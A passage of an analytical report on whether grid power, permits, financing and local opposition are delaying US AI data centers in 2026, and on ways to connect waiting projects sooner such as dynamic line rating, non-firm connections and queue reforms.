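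Evidence for a power shortage includes both unused chips and empty data centers. In a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility wasn't ready to supply them with power. These cases are a year old, and neither shows how common the problem is.

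A lack of such cases wouldn't rule out the grid as the limit either. Companies order chips to match the buildings they expect to open, so a firm that knows its power will be late may order fewer chips. Vacancy rates don't help much, because they normally measure space without a tenant and so leave out leased buildings that are still waiting for power.

Prices are another clue, because if connections are scarce, land with a large grid connection should cost much more than similar land without one. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that some companies now specialize in selling or leasing such land. Rents are easier to observe than land prices but harder to interpret, because they rise when finished data centers are scarce for any reason. *State of the Market*, by the commercial property firm CBRE, reports that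 asking rents for the largest users rose 19% around New York and 14.5% in Atlanta in the first half of 2026. They rose only 1.5% in Northern Virginia and didn't change in Silicon Valley, where space is much harder to find. CBRE attributes this to the small number of deals there.

### The claim about half of the 2026 capacity

Allianz describes half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 as "being delayed or cancelled". The claim almost certainly comes from a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate (2026). In February 2026 the firm was tracking data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity worldwide, were due to open in 2026. Roughly 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although such projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build.

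Sightline predicted that 30 to 50% of the capacity would be delayed past the end of the year. Its analyst Wang (2026) wrote in *Data center outlook* that this "wouldn't be surprising", because in the previous year 26% of the expected capacity was delayed and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates without much notice. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

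The forecast changed as it spread. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the US version to a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which used Sightline's estimate that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected in the United States was under construction. TechSpot then applied the 30 to 50% forecast to US data centers, writing that this share would be "delayed or canceled". It also gave the capacity without visible progress as 16 GW instead of 11 GW. Allianz cited only the 50% figure and presented it as a current fact. In late July, the estimate was still in the headline of Patrizio (2026), *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

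Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, also think Sightline's count is far too low. They say the two largest technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build themselves and by less than 5% for leased ones. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline's. Its steady forecast means that projects are about as late as it had already assumed, not that they are on time.

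Even Sightline's forecast implies growth. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, and Sightline expected 2026 to exceed it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 GW would still open, about a third more than in 2025.

### What companies built in 2026

Construction in the United States seems to have sped up after a short dip. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) counted a record 7.5 GW under construction in its main North American markets in the first half of 2026, about 25% more than before. Finished space there grew 33.7% in a year to 10.9 GW, so about 2.7 GW opened. These figures cover only eight metropolitan areas and leave out most of the giant AI campuses in places such as West Texas.

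JLL, another property firm, covers all of North America. Steele (2026) reports in *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* that 66 GW is under construction, 95% of it already committed to a user. Absorption in the first half of 2026 was 25 GW. Most of it must be space that tenants have reserved in unfinished buildings, because 25 GW of computers switched on in six months would equal about half the maximum demand of all US data centers in 2025. JLL says that tenants signing now are typically contracting for 2028.

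Wood Mackenzie's figures seemed to show the opposite trend. Munis (2026) reports in *'A bend in the trajectory'* that developers added 25 GW of projects to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Hertz-Shargel told her that utilities couldn't build grid and generating capacity fast enough, and that companies were concentrating on the projects they already had. He also questioned whether data centers would earn enough to justify so much building.

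That slowdown was in new plans, not construction, and it may have been small. The firm's later figures imply that developers added about 44 GW, which would make the drop from the previous quarter's 50 GW about 12% rather than half.

### Why projects run late

A project can't open before its slowest part is ready. Suppose a data center's building takes 24 months, its permits 18 and its grid connection 48. If the utility cuts the connection time by three years, to 12 months, the data center opens only two years sooner, at 24 months, because the building is now the slowest part.

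Knuhtsen and colleagues describe several late projects in detail:

| Project | Target | What happened | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW had power in mid-December | Late suppliers, slow installation of equipment |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | 250 MW across its sites by the end of 2025 | Several buildings had no cooling units in late October | Permits, a redesign for new Nvidia chips, weather |
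| Cloudburst, San Marcos, Texas | First 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026 | Work on the building shell hadn't started by June | Missing approvals |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Opening in late 2026 | First power expected in 2029 | Air permits, the gas pipeline, local opposition |

None of these delays came mainly from a late grid connection, although four cases chosen by one firm can't show how often the grid causes delays. The cause is hard to assign in New Mexico. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal staff objected that it lacked a historic preservation approval. But the project needs the pipeline only because its developers decided to generate their own power. The 2029 date is uncertain, since other SemiAnalysis analysts expect full power there in mid-2028.

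The same source can give different causes for the same delay. CBRE found that US data center construction fell in late 2025 for the first time since 2020. In March, GlobeSt's *Supply and Power Constraints Drive Strong Data Center Rent Growth* (2026) reported that CBRE attributed the decline to permits, zoning and power. By August, CBRE was attributing it to power alone.

Money has become a more common problem since then. A regulatory data firm counted at least 47 large US projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that officials rejected, in 2026. The count comes from a Financial Times story, which 정 (2026) summarized in Korean in October in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The story attributes the setbacks to a combination of power, permits and financing. That month, CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week, and some data center companies' bonds were trading at distressed prices.

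This weakens but doesn't refute Epoch AI's August argument that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders had accepted 8.5% interest on $4.5 billion of Anthropic's chip debt that no other company guaranteed. They charged 5.75% on a larger portion that the chip company Broadcom guaranteed and that would be repaid first. Strong companies could still borrow on such terms while weaker ones ran out of money, in which case total capacity might grow almost as fast, with fewer companies building it.

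### Local opposition

A community can stop a data center even if it has land, money and a grid connection. JLL reports that 79% of Americans support US leadership in AI but only 14% support building data centers in their own community. JLL calls local acceptance the industry's defining challenge.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

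The complaint about bills is well founded in some places. Allianz estimates that data centers add $1.4 billion a year to what US households pay for electricity, and that customers of just five utilities pay more than 40% of this. Those utilities serve 4.4 million households in Northern Virginia, the Pacific Northwest and Arizona:

$1.4 billion × 0.40 ÷ 4.4 million = about $127 per household a year

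The average effect of data centers across all utilities is only 0.6% of the price. At the most exposed utilities, prices rose by 24.5% between 2020 and 2024, and Allianz attributes about a third of that to data centers. McKinsey points out that old equipment and years of low investment were raising costs in many places before the AI boom. Residents can fairly complain about data centers even if most of the increase in their bills has other causes.

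Local opposition is therefore partly connected to the grid problem. New lines and substations let data centers connect sooner, but if households pay for much of that construction, more of them have a reason to vote against the next project.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly kills projects that were never close to construction. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, a temporary ban on new permits. The best-known bill was in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, but developers had less than 5 MW planned there. Four Indiana counties adopted moratoriums, but none of them had any data centers. Experienced companies often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose and try again somewhere with less opposition.

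That argument dates from June and is weaker after the November elections. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports the analytics firm Orennia's estimate that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Unlike Maine, these states matter to the industry. Texas has more data center capacity built or under construction than any other state, and CBRE ranks Atlanta first for construction activity among the eight markets it covers. Still, 191 GW is almost four times what all US data centers can draw today, so it must include many projects that would have failed anyway.

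Moving to newer markets also gets harder if opposition follows. JLL says 77% of the capacity under construction is in these markets, including West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoriums in many places around the world.

### Location and total computing

A full substation in Virginia stops a data center there, but the same chips can run in Texas or Norway. If grid limits only move data centers, total AI computing hardly changes.

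Even a single large training run can be split across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run spread over about a dozen sites, some thousands of kilometers apart. Each site processes a different part of the training data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results to update the model. The run still needs 10 GW in total, but each site needs less than 1 GW on average. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they resort to splitting runs this way.

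So far, those sites keep growing. Since 2024 the record for power capacity at one AI data center has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Each year, power grows 2.3 times and computing 3.3 times. The ratio of computing to power therefore grows by close to 40% a year, which is the rate at which AI chips become more energy-efficient.

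These growth rates also show why power matters in the long run. If data centers got no more electricity, companies could still add computing by replacing old chips with better ones, but growth would slow to something like 40% a year. To keep computing growing 2.6-fold a year, they need much more power, whether from the grid or from their own plants.

### The effect of a delay of one or two years

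The effect depends on how many projects are late. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing and expects to have 260 a year later, an increase of 160. The table shows what happens if some of those 160 units arrive after the end of the year and growth then continues at 2.6 times a year.

| Share of additions that slip | Computing at the end of the year | Shortfall | Extra time to reach 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
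| 20% | 228 | 12% | About 7 weeks |
| 40% | 196 | 25% | About 3.5 months |
| 100% | 100 | 62% | 1 year |

Even a long delay at a few sites therefore sets back the world's total computing by weeks or months. If every project were a year late, the world would have 38% of the computing it expected at that point, and with a two-year delay it would have 15%. The construction figures for 2026 show no sign of delays on that scale.

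A delay can be much more serious for a single company. Anthropic could cancel its $45 billion deal with the British firm Nscale for a data center in West Virginia if Nscale fails to finance the site or deliver it on time. Anthropic would then need to get the computing capacity from another supplier.

The leading AI companies have some room to grow without new data centers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their share went from 25% to 50%, their computing would double even if the total stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this can't continue for long, because once they use most of the total, they can grow only as fast as the total does.

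Delays in opening data centers would probably raise prices for users. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. Both estimates are rough, and the one for demand rests on indirect signs such as Google's traffic. If they are roughly right, computing power will be scarce even if every data center opens on time. Epoch AI expects customers who need the best models to pay more and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones.

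## What would connect the waiting projects sooner?

About half to two thirds of the 2,500 GW could connect without waiting for new lines, according to the IEA. More than half of that would come from non-firm connections, which let a project join the grid sooner if it accepts limits on its output or consumption at certain times. The rest would come from equipment and software that let existing lines carry more power. Grid operators are also trying to clear speculative requests out of their queues. Higher upfront costs have cut one list of data center requests in Ohio by more than half, but most of the new queue rules are too recent for anyone to know whether they speed up connections.

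### The IEA's estimate

Planners build grids for the hours of highest demand, so many lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. In *Electricity 2026*, the IEA estimates that better use of this capacity could connect 1,200 to 1,600 GW of advanced-stage projects. Non-firm connections account for 750 to 900 GW of that total and technology for the other 450 to 700 GW. The IEA's press release gives only the upper figure, "up to" 1,600 GW.

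The estimate is mainly about power plants and batteries. The agency's breakdown of advanced-stage projects lists 1,700 GW of renewables and 600 GW of batteries, and the estimate's range equals 52 to 70% of that total. The estimate measures how much capacity the grid could accommodate, not how much developers would build. If developers finished these projects at the US rate for projects with signed agreements (42 to 57%), about 500 to 900 GW would open.

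The estimate for technology assumes that everything else stays the same. Utilities would also have to include the new equipment in their long-term plans and daily operations, and regulators would have to reward them for doing so. US rules on utility profits currently favor building new lines.

The IEA gets its total by adding its two ranges, which assumes the gains are separate, but they could overlap. Suppose new sensors show that a line can carry an extra 50 MW. The operator can use that capacity to connect another solar farm, or to order fewer output cuts at one that already has a non-firm connection, but not both at once.

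### How existing lines can carry more

The IEA compares the main options as follows. Coverage is the share of the world's grids where each option could be used, and firmness is how much operators can rely on the extra capacity in all conditions.

| Measure | Added capacity | Coverage | Firmness | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 5–15% | Low | 1–2 years |
| Dynamic transformer rating | 5–15% | 5–15% | Low | 1–2 years |
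| Topology optimization | 5–15% | 10–20% | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Power flow control | 10–20% | 10–20% | Medium | 2–3 years |
| Batteries used as grid equipment | 30–40% | 1–5% | Medium | 2–3 years |
| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 1–5% | High | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating | 100–200% | 1–5% | High | 4–7 years |

Reconductoring can double a line's capacity, but gains that large apply to only a small part of the grid, so the average increase across the whole grid is 0.5 to 5%. Dynamic line rating adds an average of 1 to 4.5%. These averages understate the benefit, since one overloaded line can hold up many projects.

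Dynamic line rating adjusts the limit on how much power a line can carry as the weather changes. The limit depends on how hot the wire gets, and utilities have traditionally set it for a hot day with hardly any wind. On most days the air cools the wire better than that, and utilities can use sensors or weather data to work out how much more it can safely carry. This suits wind farms, because the wind that turns the turbines also cools the line. It helps a data center less, since the extra capacity shrinks on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioners also need power. Dynamic transformer rating applies the same idea to transformers.

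Power flow control corrects an uneven split of power between lines. Electricity divides among parallel lines according to their resistance, not their capacity. Suppose two lines can each carry 500 MW, but one has half the resistance of the other and so takes two thirds of the power. When that line is full, the other carries only 250 MW, and the pair delivers 750 MW. A device that evened out the split would raise the total to 1,000 MW. Real gains are smaller, partly because operators must leave spare capacity in case a line fails.

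Topology optimization gets a similar result with software and the switches that substations already have. The software searches for a combination of open and closed switches that steers power away from the fullest lines. Sometimes it works best to disconnect a line, which forces power onto routes with more room.

Batteries can free some of the capacity that operators hold back in case a line fails. Under the N-1 rule, two parallel 500 MW lines can together carry only 500 MW. With a 200 MW battery at each end, they could carry 700 MW. If one line failed, the battery at the receiving end would supply 200 MW and the battery at the sending end would absorb 200 MW while operators rearranged the flows. This 40% gain is at the top of the IEA's range.

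Reconductoring means hanging better wires on existing towers. Modern wires with a composite core sag less when they heat up, so they can carry more current without hanging too low. The utility keeps its route and avoids most land disputes, but it has to switch the line off during the work.

Voltage uprating raises the voltage of an existing line. Doubling the voltage doubles the power the line can carry at the same current. The uprated line needs larger insulators, more clearance from the ground, and often new towers. It also needs new transformers, which are scarce.

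Utilities can't add these gains together, because several of the measures solve the same problem. In the example of the two uneven lines, power flow control fills both, so topology optimization would then add nothing. The next weakest part of the route can also limit a gain. If a 500 MW line feeds a 550 MW transformer, a 25% increase in the line's capacity lets the route carry only 10% more power.

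### Non-firm connections

In the earlier example of a queue, solar farms A and B (100 MW each) fit on a line with room for 250 MW, but adding C (200 MW) required an upgrade. With a non-firm connection, C can start without the upgrade and reduce its output whenever the three together would exceed 250 MW, which happens only when the sun is strong enough for them to produce more than 62.5% of their maximum. At full sun C could send only 50 MW, but in the morning, in the evening and on cloudy days it could send all its power. It could also store some of the midday surplus in a battery.

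The same reasoning applies in reverse to data centers. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, explains that the slowest and most expensive upgrades are usually needed for the hours when the grid is most stressed. A data center that can reduce its demand in those hours may connect before the upgrades are ready. Sometimes it would have to cut back only if a line or power plant failed. If it is paying for a firm connection, the arrangement ends when the upgrades are finished.

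How often it would have to cut back depends on how rarely demand comes close to its peak. Imagine a region whose utility can serve 10,000 MW, exactly its highest demand so far. A 500 MW data center that runs at full power all year wants to connect. The region's demand is above 9,500 MW for only 85 hours a year, and these are the only hours when the data center would push the total past the limit:

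| Demand without the data center | Hours a year | Cut needed | Energy given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,950 MW | 5 | 450 MW | 2,250 MWh |
| 9,750 MW | 15 | 250 MW | 3,750 MWh |
| 9,575 MW | 65 | 75 MW | 4,875 MWh |
| 9,500 MW or less | 8,675 | None | None |

The data center gives up 10,875 MWh, or 0.25% of the 4.38 million MWh it could use in a year. That equals about 22 hours at full power, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours, and in most of those hours the data center keeps 85% of its power.

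Norris and colleagues made this calculation for 22 grid areas that cover 95% of US peak demand. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter demand in each area as the limits. They then increased a constant new load until the cuts needed to stay within those limits reached a chosen share of the load's yearly consumption.

| Energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
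|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Even the 76 GW exceeds the 60 GW of growth McKinsey expects in US data center demand between 2025 and 2030. But much of the room isn't where developers want to build. At the 0.5% level, the Duke team found 18 GW in PJM's territory, where utilities have committed to 78 GW of large loads, and 10 GW in Texas, where about 66 GW of requests look serious.

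The study is also more about spare capacity in power plants than in transmission lines. Norris and colleagues didn't model the transmission grid, and they warn that a flexible data center can keep regional demand below its peak and still overload nearby lines. The 76 GW therefore isn't an estimate of how much data center demand could connect without waiting for new lines.

The Duke team also assumed that a region could supply as much power in April and October as at its summer peak, but owners usually shut down plants and lines for maintenance in those months. At a federal conference in October, PJM (2026) warned that the nearly constant demand of data centers makes these months harder to manage. But the team also ignored the reserves that utilities keep above their past peaks, so in some hours the grid has more room than the study found.

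### Can data centers really cut their demand?

Some data centers already cut their power use temporarily, mostly on a small scale. A 2012 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited by Norris and colleagues, found that data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running. The trial used the kind of chips found in AI data centers, but 256 of them draw well under 1 MW.

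The largest cuts in demand have come from Bitcoin miners. They had registered more than 750 MW of computers in Texas as load that ERCOT can control, and one company at times reduced its demand by 95%. In one month it earned more from these cuts than from mining. But miners, unlike AI companies, have no customers waiting for a response, so their record is a poor guide to what AI companies would accept.

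PJM reported that on 22 July 2026, almost 3.9 GW of data centers in its territory switched to their own generators after a routine grid disturbance. That was far more power than any of these trials involved. Backup equipment can evidently take over gigawatts of demand quickly. But the switch was unplanned and affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has since proposed rules to keep data centers connected during such disturbances. An operator that wants flexible demand has to know in advance how much will disappear and when.

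The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center that published the 2025 study, defines flexibility as a binding commitment in its guidance for states. The customer must use less grid power when the utility or grid operator orders it to, either by cutting back its computing or by switching to on-site batteries or generators. Without that commitment, a planner would still have to build the upgrade in case the data center kept drawing full power from the grid.

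### What AI companies would lose by pausing

Norris and colleagues report that few data centers have joined programs that pay customers to reduce demand, because the payments were too small to justify the risk of penalties for interrupted service. In buildings with many tenants, the owner also has to settle who cuts back and who gets the money.

AI training is easier to postpone than most computing, but inference, the work of answering users, is not. ACEEE, a US research group that promotes energy efficiency, points out that inference runs continuously. It can account for up to 90% of machine learning's energy use once companies deploy their models. As more people use AI, a smaller share of the load may be easy to pause.

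Supporters of flexible connections reply that a data center that agrees to cut back can now get connected years earlier, which is worth far more than the old payments. At the earlier estimate of $10 to $12 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt data center that gave up 0.25% of its computing would lose $25 to $30 million in revenue a year. Opening a year sooner would bring $2.0 to $2.4 billion in profit at an assumed margin of 20%. That would cover the lost revenue from about 80 years of cuts, or 20 years if the cuts came to 1%.

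The calculation leaves out penalties and customers lost to more reliable suppliers. It also uses averages. In a year with a long heat wave, the cuts would be longer and would probably hit several data centers at once. Still, the gap is wide enough that the reply seems right for training, and for companies that can send users' requests to another region.

Where it isn't, the company can keep its computers running on its own power. In the example above, a four-hour battery large enough for the deepest cut would have to hold 1,800 MWh. A developer that has already built a gas plant for bridge power could run it instead. The cost then depends on the equipment, and the local air permit may limit how long the plant can run.

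### Rules that clear the queue

Non-firm connections and better lines create room on the grid, and queue rules determine which projects get it. In November 2026, BloombergNEF assessed the main rules for data centers and concluded that most are too new for anyone to measure their effect on connection times.

Readiness requirements, such as proof that the developer controls the land, are the most common reform. BloombergNEF found them simple to introduce and easy for serious developers to meet, but saw little evidence that strict versions speed up connections.

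It found stronger evidence for rules that make developers risk money. In Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power temporarily stopped accepting requests from data centers, then introduced a special tariff. The settlement behind it called for longer contracts, a minimum monthly charge and collateral from data centers above 25 MW. The list of requests then fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The tariff may add nearly $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW site, according to pv magazine's *Utilities can manage data center demand with focused tariffs and rate design* (2025). That is a significant expense for a land speculator. It is trivial for a company with a real project, because a 100 MW site costs $4.5 billion at $45 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings, so the tariff would add about 0.2%.

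A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean faster connections. An analyst at the research firm Enverus told the trade publication Utility Dive that utilities with fewer requests could, in the long run, connect large customers faster. Some of the missing 17 GW may also have moved to another utility's list.

Other states are copying parts of the approach. A Virginia tariff makes large loads pay 85% of transmission capacity costs while they build up to full demand, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large customers to disclose duplicate requests within the state, but not requests in other states such as Ohio. Martucci reports that public anger at data centers and shifting state policies are making such measures harder to settle.

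PJM relies on utilities to forecast how much new demand they will get, and has no queue of data centers to which it could apply a readiness test. In September 2026, twelve utilities presented their forecasts for large loads, and PJM began checking them under new guidelines meant to help it judge more accurately how likely each project is to open.

Where capacity is scarce, some countries make projects compete for it. BloombergNEF reports that Spain ranks applications by sustainability criteria, while German grid operators give more weight to how far a project has advanced. In Singapore, a data center must serve national strategic goals. Price isn't a criterion in any of these contests, but the French power company EDF does consider it in its tender for sites. A contest can move a good project ahead of older requests, but it doesn't add capacity to a full substation. Spain uses its contest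 in addition to the financial guarantees it already required from applicants.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is trying a process called Batch Zero, in which it studies many large loads together, much as other US operators study power plants in clusters. BloombergNEF says Batch Zero has yet to produce evidence of a positive effect, but regulators approved it only in June 2026, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it has failed.

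Britain went further and reordered its whole queue. In 2025 its system operator, NESO, stopped connecting projects in the order they had applied. A power plant or battery now has to be ready to build and fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs. Projects that fail either test lose their connection date. The plan doesn't set a limit for data centers, so they mainly have to show that they are ready. The reform is therefore probably better at removing surplus batteries from the queue than speculative data centers.

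### The US rules on large loads

On 23 October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads, according to the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report. In June 2026 FERC instead sent separate orders to regional operators. Its chairman, Laura Swett, argued that these orders were more likely to survive in court and would suit regional differences, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

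The orders still push the operators in the same direction. FERC (2026) suggested that the rules cover new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. Another law firm's summary, Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), says that the orders shift the burden to each operator but explain what FERC expects. One FERC commissioner warned that FERC will write the solutions itself if the operators fail, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

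SPP was ahead of the others. In January 2026, FERC accepted SPP's rules for large loads and a study process for the power plants that would serve them, according to Climate Solutions Law. FERC has since also approved a non-firm service there, Utility Dive reports.

PJM wanted to be able to cut off large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation, but on 9 October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Utility Dive, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). A customer can still volunteer for a non-firm connection, but the decision shows how hard it is for a grid operator to impose one.

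On 16 November the operators filed new proposals, according to Utility Dive's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). PJM proposes to study power plants and large loads together, which it says would cut the process from two years to one. Developers would have to prove they are ready and commit money earlier. Data centers could get an interim service while the grid company builds their upgrades. PJM would also show states which costs come from data centers, so the states could bill the data centers.

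In a joint study, engineers can see that a new power plant and a new data center nearby may not need a long line between them. But Miller (2026), who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow connections for both power plants and data centers. This could happen if withdrawals in one group led to withdrawals in the other and engineers had to repeat the study. Even if PJM meets its target, a faster study would not shorten the years that power plants typically need after signing a connection agreement.

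PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, which would be by mid-March 2027. Five grid operators have filed different plans for integrating large loads (POWER, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). Developers who hoped for a faster federal process now face rules more fragmented than ever (Allsup, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, 2026). For example, a company that wants to build in Ohio, Texas and Georgia has to learn three sets of rules.

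### What still needs building

The IEA presents these measures as a supplement to new lines and higher grid spending. If its estimate is right, 900 to 1,300 GW of today's queue would still be waiting even with them, and new requests keep arriving. A utility can also use some of the measures only once. After it has put the best available wires on a line, it has to find another way to add more capacity.

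Non-firm connections become less attractive as more projects use them. In the Duke study, raising the new load from 76 to 126 GW quadruples the rate of cuts, and raising it further to 215 GW multiplies that rate by five. The problem is worse for solar farms because those in the same area all produce most at the same time, so each new one on a full line adds mainly to the midday surplus.

Flexibility also provides little energy. A data center that gives up 0.25% of its consumption still needs the other 99.75%. If 76 GW of such loads ran constantly, they would use about 660 TWh a year, or 16% of what the country uses now. Existing plants could supply some of this by running more hours, but much of it would come from gas. PJM's territory would still have a shortage of new power plants even if data centers switched off on the hottest afternoons.

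The quickest measures are therefore most useful while new lines are being built. Dynamic line rating and topology optimization take one to two years, about as long as a data center takes to build. A non-firm connection could let that data center open in early 2029. If the utility started a seven-year line today, the data center would have to accept cuts to its power supply for almost five years, and longer if the utility first waited to see whether the flexible arrangement was good enough.
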